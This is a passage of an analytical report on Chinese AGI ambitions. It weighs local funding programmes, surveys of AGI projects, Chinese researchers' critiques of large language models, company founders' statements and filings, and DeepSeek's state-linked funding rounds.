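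Recruitment seems to be a large part of the purpose of Anhui's later spending. Under the 2025 version of its policies, the province covers 20 percent of the development costs of outstanding applications, up to 1 million yuan, according to Taibo's *Anhui Province issues Several Policies for Building a High Ground for Innovation* (2025). By that December it had paid out 308 million yuan under both versions, Science and Technology Daily reported. Its annual contest for *tongyong rengong zhineng* then had separate tracks for tourism, biomedicine, manufacturing and the metaverse. More than 80 percent of the teams since the contest came to Anhui have been from other provinces, and at the 2025 final local governments signed preliminary agreements for over 30 projects to move in.

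Shanghai's April 2025 notice is harder to classify. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization invited organisations to compete for tasks in five fields it called the new priorities of *tongyong rengong zhineng*: embodied, scientific, spatial, swarm and brain-inspired intelligence. These fields go beyond the chatbots of the time, and the Jamestown Foundation treats them as parts of a comprehensive AGI agenda.

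The tasks cover robot hands, batteries, weather forecasting, drug discovery, virtual worlds and drone swarms. The one on brain-inspired AI comes closest to a basic obstacle to AGI, since it deals with "catastrophic forgetting", the tendency of a neural network to lose old skills when it learns new ones. Winners had two years to do the work, and only especially good projects could expect money from the city. The commission let applicants propose their own goals for 2027 and did not ask for human-level ability.

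A smaller Shanghai programme from the same month is more plausibly AGI research. The city's science commission and the Shanghai AI Lab invited proposals on "*tongyong rengong zhineng* large models". Their guide covers research on robots that teach themselves new skills and models that keep improving as their surroundings change. In October the commission approved 21 projects and gave them a total of 9.75 million yuan, an average of less than half a million each. Anhui had paid out about 30 times that total by the end of the year.

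### Are "AI" and "general AI" interchangeable?

Chan objects that local governments use "AI" and *tongyong rengong zhineng* ("general AI") almost interchangeably, so their use of the latter tells us little about their goals. As a test of this objection, the table gives the number of items about new routes to general AI. For Shanghai, the embodied and brain-inspired fields are counted because Beijing and Anhui describe them as new paths.

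| Text | Items | Items on new routes | Standard for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2023 | 21 | 1 | None for ability |
| Anhui, October 2023 | 19 | 1 | A national lead in large models |
| Shanghai, April 2025 | 5 | 2 | Applicants' own goals for 2027 |

Chan is largely right. Replacing the longer phrase with "AI" would barely change the meaning of 38 of the 40 items in the Beijing and Anhui texts. The Jamestown Foundation quotes Beijing's clause on new paths and presents the whole document as the first local policy to treat AGI as achievable, which gives one clause far too much weight.

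Counting clauses can also mislead in the other direction, because a clause on labelling data counts as much as one that may be backed by an institute and a national laboratory. Anhui's officials, like Beijing's, distinguished the large models they were subsidising from another way of reaching general AI, so they did not always use "large models" and "general AI" to mean the same thing.

Chan's statement to Congress that Chinese policymakers do not have AGI as their goal is too broad if it includes Beijing's city government. Most of the city's AI policy is about industry, but since 2020 the city has also supported an institute whose only stated purpose is to build AGI.

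## What researchers publish and expect

Song-Chun Zhu's institute in Beijing has AGI in its name, but few other Chinese laboratories do. To find others that may be working towards AGI, analysts have searched project websites, job advertisements, scientific papers and public talks. Two teams did this before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. One counted five Chinese projects, and the other described about 30 organisations. The results differed largely because the teams were looking for different things.

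### Counting projects before ChatGPT

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, looked for every active AGI project in the world for *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017). He found 45, almost all in the United States or allied countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72, with 32 led from the United States and five from China. Chinese institutions were partners in another four. American institutions took part in six of these nine projects, so Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum thought the relationship looked more cooperative than competitive.

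The survey defined AGI as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. It included projects that, at some point between 2018 and 2020, called themselves AGI projects or were trying to build AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. Groups that worked only on deep learning, the neural-network method behind today's large models, counted only if they said explicitly that they were trying to build AGI. The survey set this stricter rule because deep learning had grown too big to cover project by project and would have crowded out the other projects.

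For these groups, the count therefore measures stated ambition. It includes OpenAI and DeepMind but would have excluded a Chinese laboratory that did similar work without announcing AGI as its goal.

The survey also relied mainly on searches in English and warns that it could have missed projects. Its figure for 2017 rose from 45 to 70 after the search was widened to include Crunchbase (a database of companies), GitHub (a site where programmers share code) and suggestions from readers. A similar search of Chinese-language sites might have raised China's figure too.

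The Chinese entries include Baidu Research, Tencent AI Lab and a small GitHub project called He4o. Two more, the China Brain Project and the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence, belong to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. These were the only projects in the world that the authors placed wholly inside a government. Both had worked with China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences, but the authors considered them largely academic. The authors found no large government project anywhere, which suggested to them that "no government is aggressively pursuing AGI for its strategic advantage".

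That seems a fair conclusion about public programmes in 2020, and the authors said secret ones were beyond their scope. But they collected most of their data between June and September, so they just missed the clearest Chinese case, the institute that Zhu returned to China to set up that September.

Hannas and colleagues used Chinese-language sources for their 2022 study. They chose organisations by professional standing, accomplishments, published research and stated aims in mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces. They picked these fields because nobody knows how general AI will come about. In theory, people might imitate intelligent behaviour with algorithms, copy the brain's structure, run a process like natural selection at high speed, invent a kind of intelligence unlike ours, or connect brains to machines.

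The list was meant as a start for a database and a "watchboard" that would alert American analysts to Chinese advances. Including marginal cases makes sense for a warning system, but it makes 30 a poor estimate of how many Chinese organisations wanted to build AGI. One laboratory on the list studies how fruit flies and monkeys process information, and another institute makes detailed images of mammals' brains. Their findings might eventually help build general AI, but neuroscientists also have good reasons to do this work that are unrelated to AGI.

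Horizon Robotics, which makes chips for smart vehicles, opened a "General AI Lab" in Silicon Valley in 2018 and advertised for researchers by saying "Our mission is to build artificial general intelligence". The lab is not on the 2020 list of 72 AGI projects, so even an English-speaking laboratory with this aim could be left off.

### From laboratories to papers

CSET reviewed papers that Chinese scientists published between 2018 and 2022, in Chinese and English. Most were about routine applications, but CSET also found "a significant body of research" on technologies that might lead to AGI. CSET concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI were genuine.

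CSET's *Summary of "China's Cognitive AI Research"* goes further and presents the papers as confirmation that China is moving towards broadly capable AI "as a matter of state policy". The papers show what scientists worked on and sometimes who paid them, which is not enough on its own to establish a state policy. The topics included reasoning, creativity and common sense, which a scientist might study to build AGI or a better household robot. CSET's evidence for the policy is the 2017 plan's single mention of general AI, which it treats as a key to dominating the field.

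The table sets out how much the results depend on what each team counted.

| Study | What counted | Result for China |
|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020 | Projects trying to build AGI, found mainly through English searches | 5 led from China, 4 with Chinese partners |
| Hannas and colleagues, 2022 | Leading organisations in three fields that might lead to general AI | About 30 described |
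| CSET, papers from 2018 to 2022 | Research on possible precursors of AGI | "A significant body", among mostly routine work |
| Hannas and colleagues, 2025 | Papers since 2021 matching terms for both general AI and large language models | 63 reviewed, 24 listed |

Keyword searches for AGI research are unreliable in both Chinese and English. A search for *tongyong rengong zhineng* will find work on chatbots as well as on human-level AI. The English term is not much more reliable. One of the 24 papers listed in 2025 has "Artificial General Intelligence" in its title but is about a chip that computes with light. The term may reflect a hope that such chips will run an AGI, but it could equally be an ambitious name for the large models of 2024.

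### Chinese critics of large language models

*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the fullest case that Chinese scientists are pursuing AGI in their own way. Hannas and colleagues argue that American companies have relied almost entirely on large language models, while China supports these models and several alternatives. If language models don't lead to AGI, China could be ahead.

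The evidence begins with public statements by leading scientists, most of whom doubt that language models alone will produce general AI. Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive, complained that the field does not clearly understand what intelligence is. Zheng Qinghua, president of Tongji University, said that the models need too much data and computing power, reason poorly, and cannot detect their own errors or identify the causes.

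Several of these scientists want to model AI more closely on the brain. Zeng Yi, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is building a system from "spiking" neural networks, in which the timing of signals matters, as it does between living nerve cells. His colleagues Xu Bo and Pu Muming suggest improving or replacing backpropagation, the standard way of adjusting a network after it makes an error, with rules closer to those of biology.

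Others emphasise embodiment. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who founded the large-model company Zhipu, says human-level AI requires it. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, expects general AI to come from combining large models with embodiment and brain-inspired methods. He says large models gain their abilities from a fixed stock of data, while an embodied system develops new ones as it interacts with its surroundings.

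Zhu compares the achievements of Chinese language models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. In his view, a general AI must handle an unlimited range of tasks, including ones nobody defined in advance, and must use its values to set tasks for itself. His proposed test therefore covers values, from self-interest to the interests of a group, as well as vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning.

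Hannas and colleagues infer from Zhu's arguments, not from any official decision, that this would also suit the Party. That may help explain why officials like his work.

They then checked whether scientists' papers matched their public statements. The team found about 35 papers in CSET's database that had mainly Chinese authors and mentioned both general AI and language models, and web searches added 43. They rejected 15 as off topic, reviewed the other 63 and listed 24 as examples of research on the problems that keep language models from becoming general AI.

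Zhu, an unusually committed critic, co-wrote six of the 24 papers. Several of the others aim to make language models work better, for example by adapting them more efficiently or training them for specialised fields. People often work on a technology's faults because they expect it to succeed. One paper, from 2021, proposes a way to control what language models write, and its authors include Tang and Yang Zhilin, who each founded a company that builds such models.

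The 24 papers on the list show that Zhu, Zeng, Xu and Tang do research on the problems they talk about, as do people at Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent. The papers were chosen as examples, so they can't show how many Chinese researchers share these doubts. Some of the doubts are also about models that are now several generations old.

### Plan or disagreement?

Hannas and colleagues call general AI "a key strategic goal of intense research efforts" in both China and the United States. This is reasonable as a statement about researchers, but it can't by itself mean that China's government has such a goal, since they say the same of the United States, where they describe private companies as leading the way. A page later they call general AI China's "state-sponsored goal", citing their own 2022 study, but that study shows only that many state-funded organisations were doing research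 relevant to general AI.

In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and former vice minister of science, said that China must "explore the development of GAI in multiple ways" (多路径地探索通用人工智能发展), including embodied, group and human-machine intelligence. The five-year plan of 2026 later called for exploring "development paths" to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, using the same Chinese words for "explore" and "path". Wu may not have influenced the drafters, but the idea of keeping several routes open was circulating near the top of the research system two years earlier. The national science foundation also has funding categories for work that joins AI and neuroscience, and Beijing's Haidian district has a three-year plan for embodied AI.

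Variety among researchers is much weaker evidence of a plan, because it also exists where nobody suspects one. The American projects on the 2020 list include Cyc, an attempt to build AI from hand-written knowledge that began in 1984, several university models of human thought, and OpenAI. Some of them had military research money, but that is little reason to think the US government arranged them as a diversified route to AGI. Hannas and his co-authors themselves observe that Chinese criticisms of language models resemble foreign ones, partly because the scientists talk to each other. Shum, for instance, endorsed an argument he attributed to the American critic Gary Marcus.

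Scientists also change their minds. In their 2022 study, Hannas and his team reported that Gao Wen was losing confidence in mainstream methods and moving towards brain-inspired ones. By February 2025 Gao was telling readers of the People's Daily that large models would remain the main route for the foreseeable future. The success of large models in between is a simpler explanation for this change than obedience to a new official line.

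Chinese officials probably know that they are supporting several approaches to more general AI, and leave scientists to argue about which is best. They could follow this policy without the leadership having decided that China should build AGI. A plan to reach AGI by several routes would require someone to divide the money between them, compare their results and drop the failures, and the published research shows no sign of this. A funding agency that accepts good proposals from rival schools would produce the same mixture of papers as such a plan.

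Papers are weaker evidence of a company's ambitions than of a researcher's, and weaker still of the state's. They can reveal a good deal about an individual such as Zhu, who has published on the same idea for years. A company laboratory's papers may reflect only what a few employees find interesting. A state grant shows that an agency thought a project worth some funding, but not that the state has made the project's aim a national goal.

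### The AGI-Next meeting

On 10 January 2026 Tsinghua University and Zhipu held a meeting in Beijing called AGI-Next. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) is an English version of about half the transcript. The speakers included Tang Jie, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent.

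Tang planned to keep scaling up large models, though he called this the "dumbest" way to make progress and warned that another billion or two might buy very little. He also wanted to find new methods, which he called scaling the unknown. He thought machines still lagged far behind people in combining information from different senses, in remembering and continuing to learn, and in reflecting on themselves. He was sure that a major new method would appear in 2026 and hoped his own team would find it.

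Yang Zhilin's talk was more technical. His team, at one of China's best-known laboratories, had recently doubled the amount its models learn from each unit of text and designed a faster way for them to handle long documents. This work was meant to improve large models, and nobody in the translated discussion proposed replacing such models with a simulated brain.

Yao thought that AI had already begun to teach itself, gradually and in narrow settings. His example was Cursor, an American programming tool whose makers retrain its model every few hours on what users have just done. He said the harder problem was to imagine what a fully self-taught system should be able to do, so that people would recognise it. Lin thought better memory would take at least another year to make AI seem like a person. Yang Qiang, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, was more interested in connecting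 large general models to small specialised ones, so that hospitals and banks could use AI without giving up private data.

The moderator asked how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Yao thought the probability "quite high", since Chinese teams quickly reproduce and often improve on whatever others discover. Lin put it at 20 percent and called that very optimistic. Yang Qiang gave no number but pointed out that China had caught up quickly on the internet, another American invention. Tang had said earlier that the gap with the United States might actually be widening, because most American models are closed and Chinese successes with open ones can give a false impression.

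These were estimates of who will lead, and the question did not mention AGI. Lin could have given the same answer whether he expected AGI within five years or never.

The speakers were more specific about what holds China back. Lin estimated that the United States has 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China. He said American companies use much of theirs for next-generation research, while his own team uses most of its computing power to meet delivery commitments. Yao pointed to the lithography machines that print circuits on chips and to Chinese businesses' reluctance to pay for software, but he thought a shortage of people willing to take big risks mattered more. He said Chinese researchers prefer problems already shown to be solvable and find it hard to commit to long-term memory or continual learning. Tang considers both among the most important problems for the next stage. When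 the moderator asked Yao which company was most likely to find the next major method, he named OpenAI.

Lin's remark about computing power is evidence that the government had not chosen Alibaba to build AGI, since it would presumably have wanted the Qwen team to have computing power set aside for research. Tang said of the government only that it might improve conditions, giving talented people more time for real innovation. However, nobody would announce a secret programme at a public meeting, and another company might have had better treatment.

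Zhang Bo, a senior figure in Chinese AI research at Tsinghua, gave the closing remarks. He distinguished three kinds of machines: those that can act, which already exist; those that can bear responsibility, which he thought desirable but very difficult to achieve; and conscious machines, which people fear most. He said companies could concentrate on the first two. He doubted that machines should simply copy human values, since people are also greedy and deceitful, and he thought governing researchers and users was more important than governing machines. He wanted AI to become a general-purpose technology available to everyone, like water or electricity. Although the meeting had AGI in its name, this goal was similar to that of officials promoting AI Plus.

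The speakers knew a great deal about Chinese AI, but they were a handful of invited guests, and several worked for companies that sell models. Their answers show that serious Chinese researchers openly discuss how to reach AGI and disagree about the obstacles, but the group is too small and selective to show how common any of these views is among Chinese researchers in general.

### Whose AGI?

The speakers may also have meant different things by AGI. Lin said that what people now call AGI is about solving the "long tail" of unusual problems, those for which a person has searched everywhere and found no help. An AI might solve such problems well and still be worse than people at many ordinary jobs.

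Zhu called AGI "a big mathematical space" in remarks to the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, quoted in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*. In Geopolitechs' summary, an AGI is an agent that learns to grow in this space step by step. Zhu described Tong Tong, his institute's simulated girl, as "really the first AGI agent". She began in one small room with toys on a desk, then moved to an apartment with a family, and later to a kindergarten and a town where she had to investigate an incident on her own.

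Tong Tong, a childlike agent that still has a lot to learn, qualifies as AGI under this definition but not under the usual one, because it is nowhere near matching people across most cognitive tasks. Zhu's claim to have built the first AGI agent should therefore not count as a Chinese claim to have reached human-level AI.

In the same interview, Zhu rejected the idea that the United States is reaching for AGI while China is content with AI Plus. He said that most company people who talk about AGI have not studied it deeply and use the term to raise money and attract attention. He has a reason to say this, since he competes with them for both. But his complaint also applies to the 2020 survey, which listed deep-learning companies if they said they wanted to build AGI.

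## What companies say and what they build

Song-Chun Zhu's complaint that people at companies use the term AGI to raise money fits many Chinese founders, who, like Zhu, need investors. It fits DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng less well, because his own hedge fund, High-Flyer, was paying for all of DeepSeek's work when he told an interviewer in 2024, "Our destination is AGI". According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, the company had no plans to raise money elsewhere.

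### Founders who say they want AGI

High-Flyer is a fund that uses computer models to trade. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, a May 2023 interview with Waves, Liang explained why the fund would start building large models. He said the work had no direct connection with finance, so he had set up a separate company for it. He also said that many of High-Flyer's first employees had worked on AI and tried several other fields before they succeeded in finance, and that AGI was "probably one of the hardest things we can do next".

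Three other founders had made similar statements by early 2025, when ChinaTalk collected them. Tang Jie said Zhipu was doing AGI research on superintelligence and "superalignment", or keeping AI under control once it is more capable than people. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". MiniMax's Yan Junjie compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the Red Army's year-long retreat in the 1930s, which Party history treats as an ordeal that led to victory. Yang came closest to giving a date, but he was describing how long the work deserves priority and may not expect to finish within ten years.

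Liang gave a much fuller account in May 2026, when he answered investors' questions online for four hours while DeepSeek was raising outside money for the first time. A purported transcript leaked in July, and The Low Down (2026) published a translation of some of the answers, warning that it had not confirmed the recording. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Fortune (2026). The gist is probably genuine, because Jiang (2026) had described the same meeting a month before the leak. Jiang's source said that Liang repeatedly promised to pursue AGI and had no interest in anything that would not make models more intelligent.

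In the transcript, Liang says that the main obstacle is continual learning, a model's ability to keep acquiring knowledge after training. He says nobody has a method that works, though his team has promising ideas. Until someone finds one, he thinks each new DeepSeek model should above all help the company build the next, which he considers "the fastest route to AGI". He expects AGI to arrive gradually, without a critical point, but at an increasing pace as AI speeds up AI research. He sees no limit yet to what language models can gain from scaling. He expects robots to come later, with AI helping to design them.

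Liang therefore accepts the dominance doctrine's claim that AI will increasingly do AI research, but apparently not its claim that a small lead will become permanent. He told the investors that model companies differ only in "time and cost", and that none of them will make windfall profits. He would be unlikely to say this if he expected the first AGI to beat every rival. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours.

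### Eddie Wu's route to superintelligence

On 24 September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), gave the most detailed public statement about AGI by the head of a large Chinese company. He spoke at the Apsara Conference, the annual event of Alibaba's cloud business, in Hangzhou. Wu defined AGI by human-level general cognitive abilities and said its goal was to free people from 80 percent of their routine work. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) has the whole speech in English.

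Wu called AGI "a new beginning" and superintelligence the destination, and described three stages leading to it. In the first, AI learns from people. The internet had put almost all human knowledge into digital form, and large models trained on it learned to converse, answer questions and reason in several steps. He thought this stage had brought AI close to the best human performance in some subjects, such as competition mathematics.

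In the second stage, which Wu said the world had reached, AI assists people by acting. A person sets a goal, and the AI breaks it into tasks and uses software or machines to carry them out. There might one day be more agents and robots than people, but the agents of 2025 could mostly handle only short, standard jobs. They would have to write their own programs for longer ones, so he considered better coding a necessary step towards AGI.

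In the third stage, AI improves itself and surpasses people. Wu thought this required direct access to raw data from the physical world, because most of what AI knows about it consists of summaries people have written. He gave the example of a car company planning next year's model. An AI with only customer surveys would do little better than the managers, but one with all the underlying vehicle data might design a far better car. Wu thought the third stage also required self-learning, in which models would build their own training systems, improve their own architectures and adjust themselves after every interaction, until they became an early form of superintelligence. He expected technological progress to then accelerate beyond anything people can imagine.

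Wu said Alibaba was optimistic about how people would live alongside such a system. He said everyone might have the equivalent of 100 graphics processors working for them, but did not discuss what would happen if the system stopped following instructions.

The rest of the speech was about Alibaba's products. Wu compared large models to an operating system and the cloud to the computer it runs on, and predicted that only five or six cloud platforms in the world would be big enough. He said Alibaba would spend 380 billion yuan on AI infrastructure over three years, and that by 2032 its data centres would use ten times as much energy as in 2022. All three stages need enormous amounts of computing power, which Alibaba sells. Wu may have been sincere, but he would have had good reason to give this speech even if he doubted that superintelligence was possible.

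Wu's vocabulary has also shifted. At the 2024 conference, according to Geopolitechs, he spoke of "the early stages of AGI transformation", which could just mean the spread of chatbots. In his September 2025 speech, the second of his three stages was "autonomous action", which he said was already under way. Six weeks later he presented the three stages again at a state-backed internet conference in Wuzhen, and according to Zhang (2025), the second stage was now AGI. If Zhang summarised him correctly, Wu had either moved AGI much closer or lowered the standard for it.

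The technology writer Afra considered the September speech the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence. She also found it a striking change for Wu, who rarely speaks in public. However, Zilan Qian's warning about treating single examples as representative applies here, because Wu's speech shows only what one very large company was willing to say. Most other company statements concern AGI rather than anything beyond it.

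### Doubters and sloganeers

Baidu's Robin Li has said that "today's most powerful AI is far from AGI" and that nobody knows how to get there. Like the scientists who advise the state, he may doubt that AGI is near and still be interested in it. Baidu has continued to develop large models, and its research arm was on the 2020 list of AGI projects.

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, has expressed doubts, and his company has also changed course. He founded 01.AI to build large models, but by early 2025 it had backed away from foundation models, the large general models on which developers build products, according to ChinaTalk. A company that does this gives up a great deal, including its best argument for a high valuation, so the retreat is strong evidence that 01.AI no longer expected to profit from competing at the frontier. It is much weaker evidence of Lee's views on AGI, since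 he might believe that somebody else will build it.

Investors' views have been less consistent. Allen Zhu, a prominent venture capitalist, called believers in AGI "delusional" in 2024, but in February 2025 he said that DeepSeek was "almost making me believe in AGI". Before DeepSeek's success, founders who talked about AGI could expect scepticism from investors like Zhu, but such talk may now help them.

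Afra describes an AGI "faith gap" in China, where people constantly talk about AGI without believing in it. During five weeks in Shenzhen, Shanghai and Beijing in 2025, she visited a Beijing bar called AGI Bar, but the founders and researchers she met admitted that they were still watching Silicon Valley, ready to follow its next breakthrough. She attributes part of the gap to a practical culture in which executives prefer to talk about "empowering thousands of industries". Her evidence is anecdotal, but it agrees with Zhu's complaint and suggests that a company can use the term without committing itself to much.

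### What a false statement would cost

A founder who exaggerates in an interview risks little beyond some embarrassment years later, and a launch speech can even benefit the company financially. In its introduction to Afra's essay, ChinaTalk notes that Alibaba's share price jumped on its cloud growth and spending plans, and suggests that this is the best explanation for the company's new story.

Wu took a political risk by talking about superintelligence. Afra recalls that Chinese technology executives had avoided grand visions since 2020, when Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators and the authorities then stopped the share sale of the company's affiliate Ant. But Wu ran the same risk whether or not he meant what he said, so his speech is better evidence that Alibaba expected officials to tolerate such talk than that he believes superintelligence is coming.

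Liang has backed his claims with more money, putting about 20 billion yuan of his own into DeepSeek's first outside funding round, some 40 percent of the total. He may have invested simply because he expected DeepSeek's value to rise. However, *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that he also told investors he had deliberately left many existing products unimproved and that his team had considered closing its consumer products in 2025. A founder who cared mainly about the share price would probably not have told them this.

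Stock market documents deserve more trust, mainly on facts and figures, because directors can be liable for false statements in a Hong Kong prospectus. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed there in January 2026. Zhipu's lawyers, Linklaters (2026), described the company as developing general-purpose large models "toward the ultimate goal" of AGI. In a filing that March, Knowledge Atlas, Zhipu's listed name, said that its "sole objective" since 2019 had been "enabling machines to think like humans". Such ambitions carry much less legal risk than facts and figures do. Neither phrase sets a level of ability, so a court could hardly rule that the company had fallen short.

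The March filing also gives a formula in which "AGI Commercial Value" equals the upper bound of intelligence multiplied by the scale of token consumption. (Tokens are the pieces of text that models process and that customers pay for.) Zhipu claims that its position in 2025 had demonstrated the formula. No AGI in the usual sense existed in 2025, so "AGI" here must be a name for what the company was already selling. In this filing, Zhipu seems to use the term both sincerely for a distant goal and loosely for its current revenue.

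MiniMax, by contrast, does not mention AGI in the overview of its listing document, but promises to advance AI towards "performing the full range of human intellectual tasks", including learning, planning and applying knowledge across fields. This is close to the usual definition of AGI, and clearer than anything in Zhipu's filing. Yet a company profile carried by Caproasia calls MiniMax "a leading global Artificial General Intelligence technology company". The company may have thought the fashionable term suited a profile better than a legal document.

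Both companies planned to spend most of the money on research and development. Zhipu set aside 70 percent for it, China Daily (2026) reported. The company's prospectus, issued under the name Knowledge Atlas, assigned about 10 percent to business partners and strategic investments and about 10 percent to working capital and general purposes. MiniMax expected to raise about HK$3.8 billion after costs and to spend around 90 percent of it on research and development, according to Liao (2025). In July 2026 Zhipu sought about US$4 billion more, roughly seven times what it had raised in January, and again listed research and development as a use (The Standard, 2026). These plans are good evidence that the companies want better models, but they don't show whether the companies want AGI or want to sell the best coding assistant.

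The risks Zhipu and MiniMax list are mostly commercial and legal. The Biggish's *Zhipu AI IPO prospectus flags compliance burden from six Chinese AI regulations* reports that Zhipu warned about censorship rules, data security and limits on military use. MiniMax warned that it had made operating losses every year and might continue to. It also faces a lawsuit from the owners of well-known film and animation characters over videos made with one of its products. A company with no plans beyond today's chatbots and video generators would have to give the same warnings.

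### Frontier work, products and open models

MiniMax had revenue of $53.4 million in the first nine months of 2025, 71 percent of it from consumer products. Talkie, an app for chatting with virtual characters, and its Chinese version brought in 35 percent of the total, and the video generator Hailuo AI brought in 33 percent. The company's general-purpose agent, the product that most resembles a step towards AGI, brought in 1.4 percent. Revenue is a poor guide to effort, though, because entertainment can fund research, and MiniMax planned to spend nearly all its new money on research.

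DeepSeek, at the other extreme, puts most of its resources into what Liang calls the "main quest" of AGI, according to *The DeepSeek Thesis*. Researchers are supposed to spend no more than half their time on tasks the company has set collectively, leaving the rest free for their own projects. But much of the work is ordinary. In the transcript, Liang says that half the company, including half of its core researchers, is labelling data because its models most need high-quality examples. The next priority is an agent that writes software. He considers this the most useful thing to build on the way to AGI, and businesses will also pay for it.

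Commercial pressure on DeepSeek has grown since outsiders invested. Some of these investors have urged it to charge for more of its products, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, and the company has been expanding its agent teams. DeepSeek is the Chinese company most committed to AGI, but Liang told investors that it could survive by selling access to its models if technical progress stopped.

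Alibaba seems to put customers first, judging by Lin Junyang's remark at AGI-Next about delivery commitments. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, also spends heavily on AI infrastructure, but it could use the same chips for AGI research or for its chatbot and video apps.

Most of these companies release open-weight models. DeepSeek has published all its models since R1 under a licence that lets anyone use them for free, so it earns nothing when other companies run them on their own machines. Alibaba had released more than 300 models by September 2025, and people had downloaded them over 600 million times. Wu wants Qwen to become the "Android" of AI, a free system that brings customers to Alibaba's paid cloud service.

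Giving away models makes little sense for a company that expects the first AGI to bring lasting power over everyone else, because competitors could study each step and catch up. The practice is therefore fairly good evidence that Chinese companies don't believe in the dominance doctrine, or at least don't think their current models are close enough for it to apply. It is not evidence that they don't want AGI. Liang seems to assume that AGI will be open, and that China's role will be to make it cheap, as it has done with many manufactured goods. A company might stop giving away its models if it came to think it was ahead.

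Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 show that Chinese laboratories want to compete at the frontier, not just apply other people's inventions. The strength of such models has convinced some observers that the companies are aiming for AGI, but it is weak evidence, because a company also needs a very capable model to sell agents or attract programmers. DeepSeek described both kinds of purpose for V4.1-Flash, its September 2026 model. According to The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026), the company designed it to be more capable and to scale to larger models, but also to run faster and handle more requests.

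How a company divides its researchers' time is better evidence of its commitment to artificial general intelligence than its models' scores, because a company has to give something up to pursue a distant goal. By that measure, DeepSeek's ambition is the most credible. The founders of Zhipu and Moonshot have stated similar ambitions for years, but they have not publicly given up as much.

### Are company aims state aims?

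DeepSeek's early history is hard to fit into the Jamestown Foundation's account, which treats the companies' progress towards AGI as part of a national strategy. High-Flyer announced its move into large models on 11 April 2023, seventeen days before the Politburo first called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. It was then DeepSeek's only funder for about three years. High-Flyer could have been responding to the State Council's 2017 plan, but that plan did not tell companies to build AGI, and Liang explained the move in 2023 as a way to find a problem hard enough for his team.

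The government noticed DeepSeek after it succeeded. In January 2025 Liang attended a symposium with officials, academics and heads of state-owned conglomerates, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. Premier Li Qiang was collecting opinions from attendees on the annual government work report. A week later, a profile by the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) told foreign readers that Liang had founded DeepSeek to advance AGI. Officials were evidently not embarrassed by this aim. Liang soon attended a meeting with Xi too, though hardware makers such as Huawei and BYD had the best seats.

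If Liang argued for AGI at these meetings, the official texts do not reflect it. The 2025 work report called for AI Plus, "the extensive application of large AI models", and phones and computers with AI. The 2026 report added open-source models but still did not mention AGI. The government had therefore adopted DeepSeek's open-source approach but not the reason Liang gives for it. The five-year plan's clause on exploring paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng* came more than a year after the meetings, and nothing connects it with Liang.

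The state's role in funding is growing, though. Several state-led funds invested in Zhipu in March 2025. That year its chief executive, Zhang Peng, also co-chaired the Bank of China's launch of a lending and investment programme for AI. DeepSeek's two funding rounds show how quickly a company's relationship with the state can change. The figures in the table come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, as relayed in Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), except for the first round's total, which comes from Jiang.

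| Billions of yuan | First round, closed by June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | About 50 | 105.5 |
| State investors' share of the total | 2% | About 27% |
| National AI investment fund | 1 | 1 |
| Tencent | 10 | 10 |
| Battery maker CATL and its chairman | 5 | 10 |

The national AI fund once planned to lead DeepSeek's first funding round but ended up with about a quarter of one percent of the company. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* explains that other investors had to commit their money for five years, without voting rights, to a partnership that Liang manages. Only the national fund invested directly and kept its vote. This gives the state a vote that Tencent, which invested ten times as much, does not have. But the fund's stake is too small to change DeepSeek's direction against Liang's wishes.

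State investors supplied roughly 28 billion yuan in the second round. They included the insurer China Life and two telephone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom. Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) describes registration records that list both telephone companies as investors in a partnership set up for this round, so they too hold their stakes indirectly. They have ordinary reasons to invest, since DeepSeek is preparing to list its shares in Shanghai and telephone companies that run data centres can sell services based on its models.

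Those investors were nevertheless buying into a company whose founder had promised to pursue AGI, and state money now pays for some of that work. This comes closer to "tasked", the third step of the four-step scale, than any official statement about a company does. It still falls short because Liang set the task himself, and neither the Party leadership nor the State Council has publicly told DeepSeek to build AGI or made the money conditional on its doing so.

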